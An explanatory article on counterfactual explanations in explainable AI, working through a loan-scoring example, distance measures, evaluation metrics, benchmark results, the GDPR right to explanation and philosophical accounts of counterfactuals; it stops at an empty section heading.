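# Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI: what makes one good, and how they relate to human causal reasoning

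## What is a counterfactual explanation of a model's output?

A counterfactual explanation states how the input to a model would have had to differ for the model to give a different, specified output. For example, a rejected loan applicant might be told, "You would have got the loan if your debt had been £5,000 lower." Such explanations are a standard tool of explainable AI, the field that aims to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Researchers have studied them mostly for decisions about individuals, with lending as the usual example. One can find a counterfactual explanation by trying different inputs and observing the outputs, without looking inside the model.

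A model here is a function from inputs to outputs, usually one that a computer has learned from past examples. The input consists of features, which are separate facts about a case, such as income or age. A classifier is a model whose output is one of a fixed set of labels, such as "approve" and "refuse".

A bank might use a classifier with two features, income and debt, both in thousands of pounds. The score is income minus twice debt, and the bank approves a loan when the score is at least 20. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 30 − 2 × 10 = 10, so the bank refuses her. On a chart of income against debt, each applicant is a point, and a straight line called the decision boundary, where income minus twice debt equals 20, separates the refusals from the approvals. The applicant's score is 10 points too low. She would reach the boundary with an income of 40 and the same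 debt, with a debt of 5 and the same income, with an income of 32 and a debt of 6, or with infinitely many other combinations. A counterfactual explanation presents one of these combinations, so there has to be some principle for choosing it.

### The closest input with the desired output

The principle that most later work starts from comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Among all the inputs that would get the desired output, choose the one closest to the actual input. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers on the subject, write this as a minimisation under a constraint:

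$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here $x$ is the actual input, $x'$ is a candidate for the changed input, $f$ is the model, $y'$ is the desired output, and $d$ measures the distance between two inputs. "Arg min" means the $x'$ that makes the distance smallest. For the loan, $x$ is (30, 10), $f$ gives the score, and $y'$ is 20 because the nearest approved input lies exactly on the boundary.

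Which explanation is closest depends on how $d$ measures distance, even for the same model and applicant. If $d$ is the sum of the sizes of the changes, lowering debt by 5 has a distance of 5, raising income by 10 has a distance of 10, and the mixed change (income up 2, debt down 4) has a distance of 6, so lowering debt alone is closest. If $d$ is the straight-line distance on the chart, the mixed change is closest, at about 4.5 compared with 5 for lowering debt alone.

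Wachter and colleagues suggested, as a first choice to refine for each task, a sum of changes in which each feature has its own unit:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, which is the median distance between the values for people in the data and the median value of that feature. A given change therefore counts as smaller in a feature that varies a lot between people. If $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is 10 for income and 2 for debt, raising income by 10 now counts as a change of 1 and lowering debt by 5 counts as a change of 2.5, so the explanation switches from debt to income.

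Their own trial shows that a poorly chosen distance can produce absurd counterfactuals. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. With an unweighted squared distance, and with race restricted to its two values in the data, the answers included a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Grade averages span a much shorter range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in them added little to the distance. With the weighted distance above, the method left all five students' grade averages unchanged and altered their exam scores, as well as race for the two Black students.

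A computer can search more easily without a hard constraint, so Wachter and colleagues folded the constraint into the quantity to minimise:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term penalizes missing the desired output, the distance penalizes moving away from the actual input, and the positive number $\lambda$ weights the first penalty relative to the second. Taking the maximum over $\lambda$ enforces the constraint $f(x') = y'$. If $f(x')$ differs from $y'$ at all, the total grows without limit as $\lambda$ increases, so only an input that produces $y'$ can be the minimum.

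In practice, one solves for $x'$ with a modest $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. For the loan, with the plain sum of changes as the distance, $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a debt reduction of £3,750 and a score of 17.5. At $\lambda = 1$ the reduction is £4,875 and the score is 19.75, and at $\lambda = 10$ they are £4,987.50 and 19.975. The score approaches 20 without reaching it, so the bank would still refuse an applicant who reduced their debt by exactly £4,987.50. The user therefore has to check the final output and, if it falls short, change the input slightly more until the score reaches 20.

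To train a neural network, a programmer holds the data fixed and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The search for a counterfactual uses the same optimisation software but holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Because a search can get stuck at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, Wachter and colleagues ran theirs from several random starts and kept the best result. The other results can give the person several different explanations.

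### Why refused rather than approved?

A person who asks "why did the bank refuse me?" usually means "why did it refuse me rather than approve me?". Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. The desired output $y'$ corresponds to the foil. An explanation that answers "why this rather than that?" is called contrastive.

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought this idea to the attention of computer scientists. He complained that most of them relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The first of his four main findings was that explanations are contrastive. The others were that people select one or two causes out of many, that causes persuade them better than probabilities do, and that explaining is a social exchange. *Contrastive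 Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) credits his review with starting a new line of research in machine learning and human-computer interaction.

One of Miller's examples shows why the foil matters. Someone asked why Elizabeth opened the door might answer "because she was hot". That is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

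Miller also saw a practical benefit for AI in an idea from the philosopher Peter Lipton, that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one. The answer need only cover the difference between fact and foil. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs, while a full explanation of the label would have to include eyes, wings and the absence of a sting. The foil a person chooses also shows which part of the model she does not understand.

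Not everyone agrees that all explanation is contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that every plain question has an implicit foil; in their view, people ask plain questions out of curiosity and contrastive ones when something surprises them. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubted the general claim and thought that traditional theories could handle contrast anyway. The dispute matters little for the refused applicant, because the obvious foil is getting the loan. It matters more when people ask "why?" without stating the alternative, and Miller counted working out the foil among the hard problems for AI.

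Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are closely related, and writers often conflate them. In Miller's usage, the foil is an alternative outcome (approval), whereas a counterfactual is an alternative to a cause (a debt of 5). The distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes, because any change of output then produces the foil. But suppose there is a third outcome, in which the bank refers applications with scores from 15 up to 20 to a loan officer. The closest input with any other output then has a debt of 7.5, which explains why the application was refused rather than referred, and the applicant may never have asked about that. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) uses this looser constraint, requiring only that the output differ from the actual one. Specifying $y'$ is safer when there are more than two outcomes.

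### How it differs from a list of importances and from a rule

A more familiar kind of explanation is a list of feature importances, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output. Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for inputs near the one in question, and SHAP, which divides the output among the features. For a score as simple as the bank's, SHAP amounts to comparing the applicant with the average one. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 8, which gives a score of 24. The refused applicant scores 14 points lower, with 10 of those points due to income and 4 to debt. Income is therefore the more important feature, but the smallest change in pounds that would get her the loan is a change in debt.

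Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that a feature can have a large importance for the model's score and no effect on the decision. Suppose an applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 20 scores 60. Her debt lowers her score by 24 points compared with the average applicant's debt, which is a large importance, but the bank would approve her with that debt, with an average debt or with none. Feature-importance methods can also disagree with each other. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) reports that, for data on oil and gas prospects, LIME and SHAP can rank the same features quite differently, and that either ranking can differ from counterfactual-based scores of how necessary or sufficient each feature was.

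Wachter and colleagues also criticized simple local models such as LIME. They drew a wavy curve for a score that depends on one variable and fitted straight lines to it around a single point. Whether a line sloped up or down depended on how much of the curve it had to cover. Someone who relied on one of these lines to reach a score of −10 would have chosen a value where the true score was 91.5, while the counterfactual gave a value that worked. They conceded that a person who wants to know how the score behaves around her own position learns little from a single point elsewhere.

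A general rule such as "The bank refuses anyone with a debt of 10 and an income under 40" covers every such applicant, while the counterfactual "with a debt of 5 you would have been approved" concerns one person and one alternative. If the applicant pays off £5,000 but her income meanwhile slips to 28, her score is 18 and the bank refuses her again, which she could not have foreseen from the counterfactual. But a rule alone may not show what would have changed an output. In MYCIN, an early medical program that Wachter and colleagues discuss, a rule identified a bacterium from its stain and shape, but a sample that failed the rule's conditions might still have been that bacterium on other grounds. For many modern models, no short and accurate rule exists. Even the small network for law students' grades had 941 weights.

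### Understanding, contesting, changing

According to Wachter and colleagues, a person might want an explanation for three reasons: to understand why a decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what to change to get a better one next time. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

Suppose the bank has recorded the applicant's debt as 10 when it is really 4. On the correct figure she scores 22 and should have the loan. "With an income of £40,000 you would have been approved" is true of the model and gives her something to aim for, but it gives her no reason to check the debt figure, whereas the explanation about debt does. For the law students, "If your exam score had been 33.5 and you had been white, you would have had an average prediction" is useless as advice, but it gives strong grounds for complaint because it shows that the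 prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part, since it reveals only some of the dependencies. Their remedy was to give people several varied explanations.

Advice about the future also rests on assumptions that a counterfactual leaves unstated. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) list several in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, including that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, and that the model stays the same over time. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that a counterfactual identifies the feature values a person needs but doesn't imply the actions that would produce them. A new job might raise her income and also change other features, and which ones change depends on causes in the world, not on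 the model. In case the model changes, Wachter and colleagues proposed that a lender could promise by contract to honour the explanation for a fixed period.

Researchers agree least about understanding as a purpose of counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues put it first, while Verma and colleagues write that counterfactual explanations "do not explicitly answer the 'why' part of a decision" and value them as guidance instead. The loan example suggests a middle position. An applicant who is told "with a debt of 5 you would have been approved" learns that her debt, given her income, was enough to get her application rejected, but not how the bank weighs debt against income, or even that income counts. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals may be insufficient where it matters how a system works, and that they do not supply the statistical evidence needed to judge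 a system for bias.

### The legal background

Wachter and colleagues wrote with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in mind, some months before it took effect in 2018. They argued that it contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the non-binding preamble. They read the binding duty to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" as requiring a general description of the system. They proposed counterfactuals as explanations that companies could give voluntarily.

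On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union read the same words more broadly. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a person in her position "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result in her case. The Court said the right's main purpose is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible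 enough.

Paragraph 62 comes closest to describing a counterfactual explanation. There, the Court says that for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to inform the customer how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result". This permits a national court to accept such information but does not oblige companies to provide it. The Court also does not mention the *smallest* variation, which is the core of the 2017 formulation. In the preceding paragraph, the Court requires that the person be able to understand which of her data were used in the decision, and a single counterfactual that mentions debt but not income might well not meet that requirement.

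The Court also ruled that a company invoking a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access. Wachter and colleagues had recommended counterfactuals partly because they reveal little about the model, provided their number is reasonably limited. Barocas and colleagues, who compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires lenders to give, see a tension between making such explanations useful and keeping the model hidden. For the bank's model, the limit on counterfactuals would have to be very low. An applicant who receives both explanations, an income of 40 with her present debt or a debt of 5 with her present income, has two points on the decision boundary and can draw the rest if she knows that it is a straight line.

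## What properties should a good counterfactual have, and how are they measured?

Researchers usually judge counterfactual explanations by seven properties: validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility, actionability, diversity and robustness. The first five apply to a single counterfactual, diversity applies to a set of them, and robustness concerns what happens when the person's data or the model changes. Most of these properties have a standard formula, so a computer can score thousands of explanations without human ratings, though the scores may not match people's judgments.

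### Validity

A counterfactual is valid if the changed input really makes the model give the desired output. The validity of a method is the share of cases in which it succeeds. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *RecourseBench*, a comparison of 27 methods, write it as

$$V = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ f(x'_i) = y' \right]$$

where $N$ is the number of people and the bold 1 stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reason for requiring validity is simple. If the bank tells the refused applicant that a debt of 6 would have been enough, it has told her something false, because her score would still have been only 18.

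Invalid counterfactuals can also distort the other measures. *FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) compared seven methods on 1,000 cases from each of six datasets, and calculated every other measure over the valid counterfactuals only, since the size of a change that fails means little. On credit default data, a method called REVISE found valid counterfactuals for only 22% of people. Its changes were the third smallest on average, but that average excluded the 78% for whom it failed, who may well have been the hardest cases.

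### Proximity and sparsity

Proximity is the average distance between the actual and changed inputs, and sparsity is the average number of features that differ:

$$P = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} d(x_i, x'_i) \qquad\qquad S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - x'_i \rVert_0$$

The double bars with a subscript 0 count the features whose values changed. For both measures, lower is better. A small change preserves most of the person's real situation and is usually easier to bring about. A change to few features is easier to describe and remember, which is why Wachter and colleagues wanted a distance that favors counterfactuals that leave most features unchanged.

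The table compares three ways for the refused loan applicant (income 30, debt 10) to make up the 10 points she lacks. L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and L2 is the straight-line distance. Weighted L1 divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (10 for income and 2 for debt) before adding them.

| Counterfactual | L1 | L2 | Weighted L1 | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
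| Income 30, debt 5 | **5** | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Income 32, debt 6 | 6 | **4.5** | 2.2 | 2 |
| Income 40, debt 10 | 10 | 10 | **1** | 1 |

Each distance gives a different counterfactual. Cutting debt by £1,000 adds 2 points to the score, while raising income by £1,000 adds only 1. L1 treats these two changes as equally large, so the closest counterfactual changes only debt. L2 squares the changes before adding them, so one large change counts for more than several small ones with the same total. It therefore spreads the change over both features in proportion to their effect on the score. Under weighted L1, one unit of distance is either £10,000 of income, which adds 10 points, or £2,000 of debt, which adds 4, so only income changes. Straight-line distance with the same weights would give a fourth answer, an income of about £38,600 and a debt of about £9,300.

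Wachter and colleagues preferred the median absolute deviation to the more usual standard deviation because a few extreme values affect it less. But it measures how much people differ from each other, which is a poor guide to how easily one of them could change. For example, the large difference between cleaners' and surgeons' incomes doesn't make it easier for a cleaner to earn another £10,000. The formula also fails if more than half the applicants have no debt, because it divides by the median absolute deviation of debt, which is then zero.

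Sparsity doesn't measure the size of a change, so one change of £50,000 scores better than two changes of £500. The count is also hard to minimise with gradient-based search because it jumps between whole numbers. Most methods use L1 as a substitute or undo unnecessary changes afterwards. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi found that the six earlier methods they tested still changed between 89% and 100% of the numerical features on average. Their own method, FlowCF, trains an extra neural network to decide which features may change and keeps the rest unchanged. It changed 29% of the numerical features, and the average change per feature was 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for the best of the others. However, its counterfactuals were valid in 94% of cases, compared with 100% for two of the older methods.

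### Plausibility and adversarial examples

A counterfactual is plausible if the changed input resembles the data on which the model was trained. One common measure is the average distance from the changed input to its $k$ nearest neighbours, $z_1, \dots, z_k$, in the training data:

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} d(x', z_j)$$

Suppose the past applicant closest to "income 30, debt 5" had income 30 and debt 9, and the one closest to "income 40, debt 10" had income 41 and debt 10. With $k = 1$ and L1 distance, the debt counterfactual is 4 away from the data and the income counterfactual is 1 away. The income counterfactual is therefore more plausible, although it is twice as far from the applicant herself.

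The other common approach is to estimate a density, which is high where cases are common and low where they are rare. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, does this with a normalising flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution until it fits the data and can then give the density at any point. The benchmark fits a separate density for each output, so a counterfactual for a refused applicant has to resemble applicants the model approves, not just applicants in general. It reports the logarithm of the density, so a difference of 1 means a density about 2.7 times as high.

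Plausibility matters most when the input has many features. Suppose a classifier scores a picture of 10,000 pixels by adding up their brightness values, each from 0 to 255, with a weight of 1 or −1 for each pixel. If the score is 10,000 short of a different label, changing every pixel by one step in the right direction is enough to reach it, and nobody would see the difference. This invisible change is the closest counterfactual, with an L2 distance of 100. Changing 50 pixels by 200 steps each would also close the gap, but at an L2 distance of about 1,400.

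An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered imperceptibly or meaninglessly to change a model's output. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that DeepFool, an algorithm for attacking image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that produces a different label, which is "a counterfactual by a different name". They suggested that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. Training constrains a model's outputs where there are data and leaves them more or less arbitrary elsewhere, so the nearest part of the decision boundary may lie where no real case would fall. They concluded that coming from a possible world is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original input.

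An adversarial example is still a valid counterfactual, and it is useful to an engineer looking for weaknesses in a model, but not to someone who wants to know why the model labelled her scan "tumour". The oracle score used in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) could catch some of these cases by checking whether two independently trained classifiers also give the changed input the desired label. This works when only one model has the weakness, but adversarial examples often fool several.

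Requiring plausibility also has drawbacks. *PAR* (2026) reports that more plausible counterfactuals are often further from the original input. They can also include changes that have nothing to do with the decision, because the changed person has to resemble typical members of the other group. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi asked several methods to change a portrait so that a classifier would label it "male". Two of them, REVISE and CCHVAE, which search within a learned model of the data, also made the person look older. Most men in the photo collection were older, so an older face was more typical. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on age.

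Plausibility also has no agreed measure. *CEL*, the PyPI software page for Furman and colleagues' benchmark, lists density alongside two scores for detecting outliers. It also lists seven versions of proximity.

### Actionability

A counterfactual is actionable if the person could bring the change about. The usual approach is to define a set $A(x)$ of permitted inputs for a person with input $x$ and to search only within it:

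$$\arg\min_{x' \in A(x)} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

The set of permitted changes might exclude any change of birthplace, for example, or allow age to go up but not down. One can then score a method by the share of its counterfactuals that make only permitted changes. Actionability is essential for recourse, which is action a person can take to obtain a better decision from the model.

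Researchers often list the features that may not change, but these lists can be crude. For data on the risk of reoffending, Ahmed and colleagues hold race, sex and age group fixed but let criminal history change. This permits counterfactuals with fewer past offences, although nobody can undo an offence. A single list for everyone also ignores differences between people. If our applicant can raise her income by at most £5,000 and cut her debt by at most £3,000, none of the three counterfactuals in the table is within her reach. Even the mixed one requires cutting debt by £4,000. An income of 34 and a debt of 7 would work. If she can cut her debt by only £2,000, her best possible score is 19, so she has no actionable counterfactual.

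Requiring counterfactuals to be actionable can also get in the way of other purposes, such as detecting bias. The law students in Wachter and colleagues' experiment could not change their race, but the counterfactuals that changed it were the ones that revealed the model's bias. Lists of which features a person can change also treat each feature as if it could change alone, but whether it can depends on how features affect each other in the world.

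### Who chooses, and how diverse sets help

A model with a numerical feature usually has infinitely many valid counterfactuals for one decision, as the bank's does. All these explanations are true, so validity alone doesn't determine which one the applicant should get. The bank or its software supplier normally chooses the distance measure, which features may change and how many explanations to present. A bank that would rather not discuss how it uses income could choose unweighted L1 distance and truthfully tell our applicant only about her debt.

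One response is to give people several different counterfactuals and let them choose. Ahmed and colleagues justify this by noting that people have preferences the method cannot observe. The applicant may know she is about to get a pay rise, or that a relative has offered to pay off part of her debt.

Running the same search from several random starts, as Wachter and colleagues did, may yield near-duplicates. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiCE that searches for the whole set at once and rewards differences within it. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) sets out the quantity that DiCE minimises, which for counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ is

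$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{loss}(f(c_i), y') + \frac{\lambda_1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}$$

The first term, the loss, penalises counterfactuals that miss the desired output, the second penalises distance from the person, and the third rewards diversity. $K$ is a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, with 1 for identical ones and values near 0 for very different ones. Its determinant, $\det(K)$, is 0 if any two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as they all move apart. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms.

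With two counterfactuals, the determinant is $1 - K_{12}^2$. "Income 40, debt 10" and "income 39, debt 9.5" are both valid for the loan, but their weighted L1 distance is only 0.35, which gives a determinant of 0.45. Replacing the second with "income 30, debt 5" gives the applicant a meaningfully different option and increases the distance to 3.5 and the determinant to 0.95.

A simpler measure of diversity is the average distance between pairs in a set of $m$ counterfactuals:

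$$\frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(c_i, c_j)$$

A method can inflate this score by suggesting very large changes, so Ahmed and colleagues report it together with the average distance from the person. For a neural network trained on German credit data, DiCE's counterfactuals were on average 1.07 apart and 1.10 from the person. For a rival method, which picks counterfactuals from the training data, the averages were only 0.26 and 0.23. Diversity can also conflict with plausibility. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025), which compares eight algorithms on 140 datasets, reports this conflict especially where features are strongly related. If nearly everyone with a high income also has a large mortgage, there are few realistic ways to vary one without the other.

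### Robustness

Robustness covers two different worries. One is that very similar people may get very different explanations. If $c(x)$ is the counterfactual that a method gives for input $x$, one can measure this as the largest change in the counterfactual that a small change $\delta$ in the input can cause:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; d\big(c(x), \, c(x + \delta)\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in the input that still counts as small. Suppose another bank approves anyone with an income of at least £40,000 or a debt of at most £5,000. Under L1, an applicant with an income of £35,100 and a debt of £10,000 is £4,900 from the income threshold and £5,000 from the debt threshold, so the bank tells her to earn more. Her neighbour has the same debt but an income of £34,900, which puts him closer to the debt threshold, so he is told to pay off debt. Both explanations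 are correct, but the two applicants could reasonably suspect that the bank had treated them differently. A low score on this measure is not always desirable, because a method could achieve it by giving everyone the same distant counterfactual.

This kind of instability also makes manipulation possible. Many methods start at the person's data and follow the slope of the model's score until they can improve no further. If slightly adjusting the starting data can lead the search to a counterfactual that requires much less change, a dishonest lender could make that adjustment only for a favoured group. An auditor who ran the search on the unadjusted data might find that all groups needed similar amounts of change and conclude that the lender treated them alike.

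A counterfactual may also stop being valid, either because the person doesn't hit the target exactly or because the lender retrains the model. The closest counterfactual is the most vulnerable because it lies right on the decision boundary. If the applicant cuts her debt to 5 and the bank meanwhile raises its threshold from 20 to 21, it will refuse her again. Cutting her debt to 3 would have given her a score of 24, 4 points above the original threshold, but she would have had to pay off another £2,000.

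Ahmed and colleagues measure robustness to retraining as future validity, the share of counterfactuals that work on both the current model and a later one:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ f_{\text{current}}(x'_i) = y' \text{ and } f_{\text{future}}(x'_i) = y' \right]$$

A test of seven methods that aim at robustness used two neural networks, one trained on a German credit dataset and a "future" one trained on a related dataset. LARR kept a validity of 1.00 on both networks. The other six had validities between 0.34 and 0.76 on the future network, with APAS falling from 0.92 to 0.42. Robust methods can also require a person to make many changes. On another credit dataset with 20 features, two of the seven methods, ROAR and RBR, changed all 20.

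### Which requirements can hold together?

Benchmarks can show that existing methods fail to meet some criteria, but not whether a better method could meet all of them. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) use proofs to address this question. They treat an explanation as a set of feature values and consider two types. A sufficient reason consists of values that the case lacks and that would change the output, as in "if your debt had been 5". A necessary reason consists of values that the case has and whose absence would change the output, as in "if your debt had not been 10". They state nine axioms that a method might satisfy.

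| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same output get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | The explanation contains only values that the case has. |
| Coreness | The explanation contains only values shared by all cases with that output. |
| Sceptical validity | Replacing exactly these values changes the output, whatever the replacements. |
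| Novelty | The explanation contains only values that the case lacks. |
| Strong validity | Every possible case with these values has a different output from the actual one. |
| Weak validity | Putting these values into the actual case changes its output. |

They prove that no method can satisfy success together with any of these combinations for all models and cases:

- coreness and non-triviality
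- feasibility and sceptical validity
- feasibility and weak validity
- novelty and strong validity
- feasibility, novelty and non-triviality
- feasibility, equivalence and non-triviality
- novelty, equivalence and non-triviality

Success appears in every conflict because a method that never gave an explanation would satisfy the other eight axioms, since it would have no explanation that could break them. The conflicts therefore show what a method must give up to always provide an explanation. Some conflicts are almost a matter of definition. For example, an explanation that contains only values the case has, and also only values it lacks, must be empty.

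Novelty and strong validity can also conflict. Suppose a model approves people who tick exactly one of two boxes, and someone has ticked neither. Ticking either box would get her approved, but a tick in that box does not guarantee approval, because people who tick both are refused. So no set of new values is certain to work regardless of the rest of the form. Feasibility and sceptical validity conflict in a similar way. In one of Amgoud and Cooper's examples, a program suggests an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity, and it suggests the cinema when the weather is freezing and the friend likes reading. Whether we change the weather, the activity or both, some new values leave the suggestion the same. The program would still choose the cinema if the weather were mild, if the friend liked climbing, or if the weather were mild and the friend liked skiing.

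Any combination of axioms is possible unless these conflicts or the logical links between the axioms rule it out. In particular, success, novelty and weak validity can hold together, and ordinary counterfactual explanations are based on this combination. Amgoud and Cooper show that a method satisfies these three axioms exactly when it ranks the candidate sets of new values, with valid sets above all others, and returns those at the top. Proximity and sparsity are two ways of ranking them. Amgoud and Cooper place nearly all existing methods in the wider family that satisfies novelty and weak validity.

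Ordinary counterfactuals, however, lack strong validity. "With a debt of 5 you would have been approved" is true for an income of 30 but false for an income of 28. If no applicant ever has a debt above 20, the bank could instead say, "With an income of 60 you would have been approved whatever your debt." That explanation has strong validity, but it requires an extra £30,000 of income when £10,000 would be enough. The guarantee of success also depends on being able to change any feature, so it can fail when actionability rules out some changes.

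Even when a counterfactual exists, finding the best one may be hard. Amgoud and Cooper prove that finding the closest counterfactual is NP-hard for models that consist of a known logical formula over yes-or-no features, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Practical methods for complex models therefore often return a good counterfactual that may not be the best.

### How current methods trade one property for another

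Furman and colleagues benchmarked methods on the same data and models, using both a linear classifier and a neural network for the classification tasks, and found that no method was best on every measure. Among methods that explain individual decisions, CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals and DiCE changed the fewest features. But their counterfactuals had lower densities than those from PPCEF and CCHVAE, which were almost all valid and highly plausible. CCHVAE was also much faster than CEGP, a method that moves inputs towards typical examples, taking 11.7 seconds on average compared with 474.4.

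The trade-off was starker for methods that explain many decisions at once. AReS looks for a fixed change that works across a whole population, which would be much easier to publish and check than thousands of individual explanations. Its validity was only 0.17 on US census data, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high income. GLANCE, which allows different changes for different subgroups, reached the high validity of methods that explain one decision at a time. T-CREx suggested smaller and more plausible changes than GLANCE, but they succeeded far less often.

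Ahmed and colleagues' results quantify the trade-off between proximity, sparsity and plausibility. The table shows three methods that all achieved perfect validity for a linear credit-risk model with 20 features. The last column is the average distance to the five nearest neighbours in the training data.

| Method | Features changed | Distance from the person | Distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
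| Wachter and colleagues' method | 7.7 | **0.13** | 0.17 |
| CoGS | **1.0** | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CFVAE | 12.8 | 2.14 | **0.03** |

CoGS changed a single feature for each person, but the total change was more than twice as large as with Wachter and colleagues' method. CFVAE, which generates counterfactuals from a learned model of the data, produced the ones closest to real cases. However, they changed most of each person's features, and the total change was about 17 times as large as with Wachter and colleagues' method. An applicant would have to change almost everything about her finances to match such a counterfactual and resemble a typical approved customer.

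These figures come from at most 50 people per dataset, mostly with the methods' default settings, and they can change sharply with the model. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the linear model with a neural network, the validity of Wachter and colleagues' method fell from 1.00 to 0.70 on the credit data. CFVAE's validity stayed at 1.00 on the credit data but fell from 1.00 to 0.38 on the reoffending data.

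Rankings also vary between benchmarks. DiCE changed the fewest features of the individual methods that Furman and colleagues tested. On Ahmed and colleagues' credit data, however, it changed 7.2 of the 20 features, while CoGS, which Furman and colleagues did not test, changed 1.0. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi counted numerical and categorical features separately and found that DiCE changed 89% of the numerical features but only 15% of the categorical ones, such as occupation.

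## When does a counterfactual about a model tell us about causes in the world?

"With an income of £40,000 you would have been approved" can mean two things. The first is that the bank's program would have approved the application if the form had stated an income of 40 and the same debt of 10. This is a causal claim about the program, and anyone with access to the program can test it by entering those numbers. The second is that the applicant would have got the loan if she had really earned £40,000. That also depends on what else a higher income would have changed in her life. People who earn more often take out larger mortgages and car loans, and this bank counts debt against applicants.

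Wachter and colleagues intended their counterfactuals to describe only the model. They compared its output to a belief and noted that we can say what would change a belief without knowing whether it is true. But a refused applicant usually wants to know about her life, not about a hypothetical form, and experiments suggest that people read such statements as claims about causes in the world.

### Closest worlds

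The best-known account of what makes the second kind of claim true comes from the philosopher David Lewis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains, his 1973 theory relies on similarity between possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. Lewis then used counterfactuals to define causation. In the simplest case, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first.

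Wachter and colleagues borrowed the phrase "closest possible world", but they measured the distance between two lists of features. Lewis compared whole worlds, including their histories and laws of nature. In the closest world where the applicant earns £40,000, history matches ours until shortly before her pay rises. Then a "small miracle", a local breach of the laws, raises her pay, and everything afterwards follows the usual laws. If people like her borrow more when they earn more, she will too. Keeping her debt at £10,000 would take a second miracle, so the closest list of features may not describe the closest world.

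But "similar" is vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers first developed similarity accounts to study the logic of counterfactuals, and attempts to use them to decide which particular counterfactuals are true have met intense criticism.

### Abduction, action and prediction

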